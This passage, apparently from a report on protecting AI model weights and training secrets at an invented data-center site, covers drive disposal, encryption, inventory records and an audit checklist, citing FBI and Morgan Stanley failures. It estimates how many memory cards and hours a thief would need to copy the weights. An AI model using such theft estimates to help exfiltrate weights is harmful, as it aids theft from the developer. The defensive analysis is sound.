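The FBI has had trouble with the second condition. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Inventory Management* (2024) describes a facility where the bureau destroys old storage devices. Staff tracked computers by a label on the case, but they did not track hard drives after removal or ask why a computer had arrived without its drive. Loose drives, some marked Secret, sat on pallets for up to 21 months because the facility destroyed them last. The building had 395 people with active access, including 63 contractors from at least 17 companies.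 A camera near the destruction area did not work. A supervisor and a contractor confirmed that they would not know if someone took drives from the pallets.

The invented site has a milder version of the same problem. It records when it buys and destroys each drive, but not when a technician removes one from a server. About 15 drives arrive in the repair room each week and 120 are waiting there, so the average drive waits eight weeks. A drive could go missing in that time without anyone looking for it.

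Destroying the key before the drive leaves the hall would help most. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly suggest that staff could cryptographically erase an office computer's storage at the user's desk before sending it away. If each drive has its own wrapping key in the security module, staff can destroy that key even when the drive no longer responds. Chandramouli and Hibbard's final guidelines clarify when an organization may rely on keys managed outside the drive. If a repaired drive goes back into service, reloading the weights at 3,000 MB/s takes only about half an hour.

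For the inventory, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise keeping records at three points: when a drive enters the organization, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it reaches the place where staff will erase or destroy it. The invented site lacks the second record, which a technician could make in a few seconds by scanning a barcode.

A locked cage and weekly destruction would reduce the number of waiting drives from 120 to about 15. The FBI installed a cage after the inspectors raised their concerns. Because the site has only six regular staff, it can also screen everyone who leaves the room, and guards would look for whole drives instead of memory cards.

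Certificates from an outside disposal company are useful only if somebody reads them. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the brokerage hired a moving company to clear out two data centers. The movers sold the equipment to a firm that Morgan Stanley had never vetted. They then sent Morgan Stanley that firm's "certificates of indemnification" and called them certificates of destruction, though they recorded only that the firm had taken possession of the devices. Nobody at Morgan Stanley reviewed them. The brokerage learned of the problem nearly a year after the project ended, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought some of the drives in an online auction and could read the data.

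Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $35 million penalty, which also covered other failures.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Some of the facts behind these decisions could be wrong or change, so the reviewer repeats the assessment, changing one assumption each time. The decisions change if encryption is missing or screening is careless, but not if the cards or the model are larger.

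If 4 TB microSD cards replace 2 TB ones, a thief needs two cards instead of three. Copying at the UHS-I limit still takes about 15 hours in total, because the larger cards use the same connection. The ports are still closed and the weights are still encrypted, so the site has no reason to change its rules.

If the model grew fourfold, to 40 trillion parameters, the plan would change little because nothing in it relied on the model's size. The weights would take up 22.5 TB and need twelve 2 TB cards, with a total volume of about two cubic centimeters. Copying them at the UHS-I limit would take two and a half days. A 245 TB drive could still hold ten copies. An 8 TB drive could hold only about a third of the model, but the repair room should treat those drives as before because a part that large might still be dangerous.

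Suppose that the site never turned on encryption for its 8 TB drives. A thief who takes one that holds a full copy of the model can read it, and no longer needs a key, an open port or 15 hours. None of these drives should therefore go to the repair room, back to the manufacturer or to a reseller. Two people should destroy failed ones under supervision in the hall. If ten fail each week and each would have earned a credit of $3,000, roughly the retail price of a consumer drive that size, the company gives up about $1.5 million a year, which is a reasonable price to protect a model that may have cost hundreds of millions to train.

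Turning on a drive's encryption may leave the files already on it readable. Morgan Stanley's branch offices had devices that could encrypt data, but according to the SEC, the firm did not activate the feature until 2018. Even then, because of a manufacturer's flaw, the software encrypted only new data and left older files readable. The firm later found that 42 branch devices were missing. At the invented site, staff should sanitize each working drive, turn on encryption, and only then reload the weights. They also need to account for every drive of that type that has ever left the building, because the company may already have lost a copy.

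For the last change, suppose the monitoring software starts showing each running job's training settings on the compute hall's screens, to help technicians diagnose faults. The phone ban, previously the least useful control in the hall, now stops people from capturing the whole page in a photograph.

But the ban can't stop 40 technicians from reading the settings. The number of people who know them rises from 25 to 65, and on the same assumption as before, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 2.5 to 6.3 percent. The best response is to show a job number instead of the settings, which costs almost nothing. If the technicians need the settings, the company should add them to the recipe's list of authorized readers and apply the research room's rules in the hall, including the one on notebooks.

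Such a change could also affect the building. Thiergart and colleagues would base a site's construction requirements partly on whether it has to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights and keys. A company that lets secrets onto the hall's screens may therefore need a more expensive hall.

### Signs of a mismatch, and how to check them

An auditor who finds any of these signs should look more closely at whether the site's controls suit what it holds.

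- Nobody can say what a rule protects. Ask the person responsible for each rule to name the target, its form and its size.
- The company relies on its weights being too big to carry. Recalculate their size at the lowest precision that still gives a useful model, then compare it with the largest cards and drives now on sale.
- Records describe drives as "encryption capable". Take a drive of each type, connect it to an isolated computer that has no keys, and confirm that nothing is readable. Also check whether staff turned on encryption before or after they first stored data.
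- Staff track servers but not the drives inside them. Choose 60 drives at random from the purchase records and ask to see each one or its certificate. If 5 percent are missing, this sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Then choose some drives in the repair room and look for them in the records.
- Certificates don't match the inventory. Check the serial numbers, the method of destruction and the name of the company that did the work. A mismatch may be innocent: Morgan Stanley once found that its drives carried several serial numbers and that its contractor had recorded different ones.
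- Far more people can open a secret than use it. Compare the access list with the names of those who opened the file in the past three months.
- Secrets are visible to people who don't need them. Stand where technicians, cleaners and visitors stand, and read the screens and whiteboards.
- A control exists only on paper. Ask for ten minutes of yesterday's footage from a particular camera, or for the last alarm about an unusual transfer and a record of who responded.
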